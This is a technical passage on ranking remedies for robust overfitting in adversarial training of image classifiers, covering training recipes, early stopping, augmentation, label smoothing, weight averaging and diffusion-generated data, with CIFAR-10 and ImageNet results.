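Suppose a trainer has a ResNet-18, a dataset about the size of CIFAR-10 and no way to generate images. It is worth checking first whether someone else has already generated them. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues used sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images released by an earlier group. If nothing suitable exists, a reasonable order is:

1. Start with a well-tested recipe. Pang and colleagues recommend stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Replacing this optimiser with Adam lowered their ResNet-18 from 48.5% to 44.0% under AutoAttack.
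2. Hold out 1,000 images, save the most robust checkpoint and keep a running average of the weights. Neither step requires another training run.
3. Add augmentation, beginning with a mild version and increasing its strength while the best checkpoint improves.
4. Use label smoothing of 0.1, or self-distillation if there is enough compute for a second run.

Early stopping comes before augmentation because it shows whether augmentation raises peak robust accuracy or only slows the later decline. Softened labels might add a little to the combined gain from weight averaging and augmentation, but their gains were measured with simpler training recipes and may not carry over in full.

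Fine-tuning the smoothing strength is not worthwhile on a small validation set. If two networks give different predictions on a tenth of the images, reliably detecting a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy would take about 16,000 images, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

Plotting robust accuracy on both training and held-out images helps show whether augmentation is too weak or too strong. If accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the held-out images, the network is memorising and probably needs stronger augmentation. If both accuracies are low and close together, the augmentation is probably too strong, and the remedy is to weaken it or use a larger network.

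The trainer should plot robust accuracy separately for the averaged weights. If it drops just after a cut in the learning rate, restarting the average may help. If the accuracies of the averaged and the latest weights later decline together, averaging cannot fix the overfitting. Before accepting any change, the trainer should also run AutoAttack on the saved checkpoints, because a gain that appears only under PGD may come from gradient masking.

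### A large network with ample compute

With a generator and plenty of compute, extra images become the first remedy to try, and strong augmentation is no longer a sensible default. Practitioners can start with class-conditional generated images, pad-and-crop, weight averaging and light label smoothing, then use the remaining compute for more images, longer training and a larger network.

Using more generated data and training for longer improves robustness much more than further regularisation does. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, going from one million generated images and 400 epochs to five million and 800 epochs raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the 70-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points. Increasing these to 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, with a larger batch size, added another 2.8 points. Label smoothing added half a point on the smaller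 network.

Before a long run, the trainer should calculate how often each generated image will appear. With 40,000 generated images per epoch for 2,000 epochs, each image in a set of 50 million appears 1.6 times on average. If robust accuracy on held-out images still starts to fall while training accuracy rises, the set is too small for that network and schedule, and it is better to try generating more images before adding CutMix.

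If training and held-out accuracy are close together and both are still rising when the run ends, the run was too short. If both have levelled off, the network is probably too small, though the learning rate may also have fallen too early. A longer run is a simple way to test whether the schedule ended too soon. If accuracy stays flat, network size is the more likely cause.

The trainer should plot accuracy on real and generated images separately. If robust accuracy is high on new generated images but low on held-out real ones, the generator's images differ too much from the real data or have unreliable labels. A better generator might help, but raising the share of original images in each batch is easier to try.

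Early stopping adds little robust accuracy in this case, but all these checks still require the validation set. The validation set also protects a long, expensive run from an unexpected decline.

### ImageNet and vision transformers

Nearly all the evidence for this ranking comes from small images and convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues provide the most useful recent test of synthetic images beyond that setting. On ImageNet at 4/255, four million generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.9 points. The network had already been pretrained with DINOv3, which learns from unlabelled images, so synthetic images can still help after pretraining on a large outside dataset.

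Four million generated images provide about three for each ImageNet photograph, while one million provide 20 for each CIFAR-10 photograph, so the gain on ImageNet may be well short of its maximum. Matching the CIFAR-10 ratio would take about 26 million images. At the resolution Huang and colleagues used, each would have 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Their vision transformer also did well on CIFAR-10 when trained with generated images, so the method is not specific to convolutional networks.

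These results support ranking synthetic images first, but they don't establish how the other remedies rank. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is much broader, with 1,440 training configurations across six datasets and 40 pretrained architectures, but it compares architectures, pretraining, losses and ways of updating the pretrained weights rather than these four remedies.

Pretraining could change how the four remedies rank. Fine-tuning a pretrained network usually takes fewer epochs than training from scratch, and ImageNet has over a million photographs, so the network sees each one fewer times. If repetition drives robust overfitting, early stopping and augmentation should have less overfitting to correct. But a large transformer may memorise images after fewer repetitions. One could test this directly by fine-tuning the same ImageNet network with each remedy alone and with synthetic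 images, then comparing AutoAttack accuracy at the best and final checkpoints over several runs.
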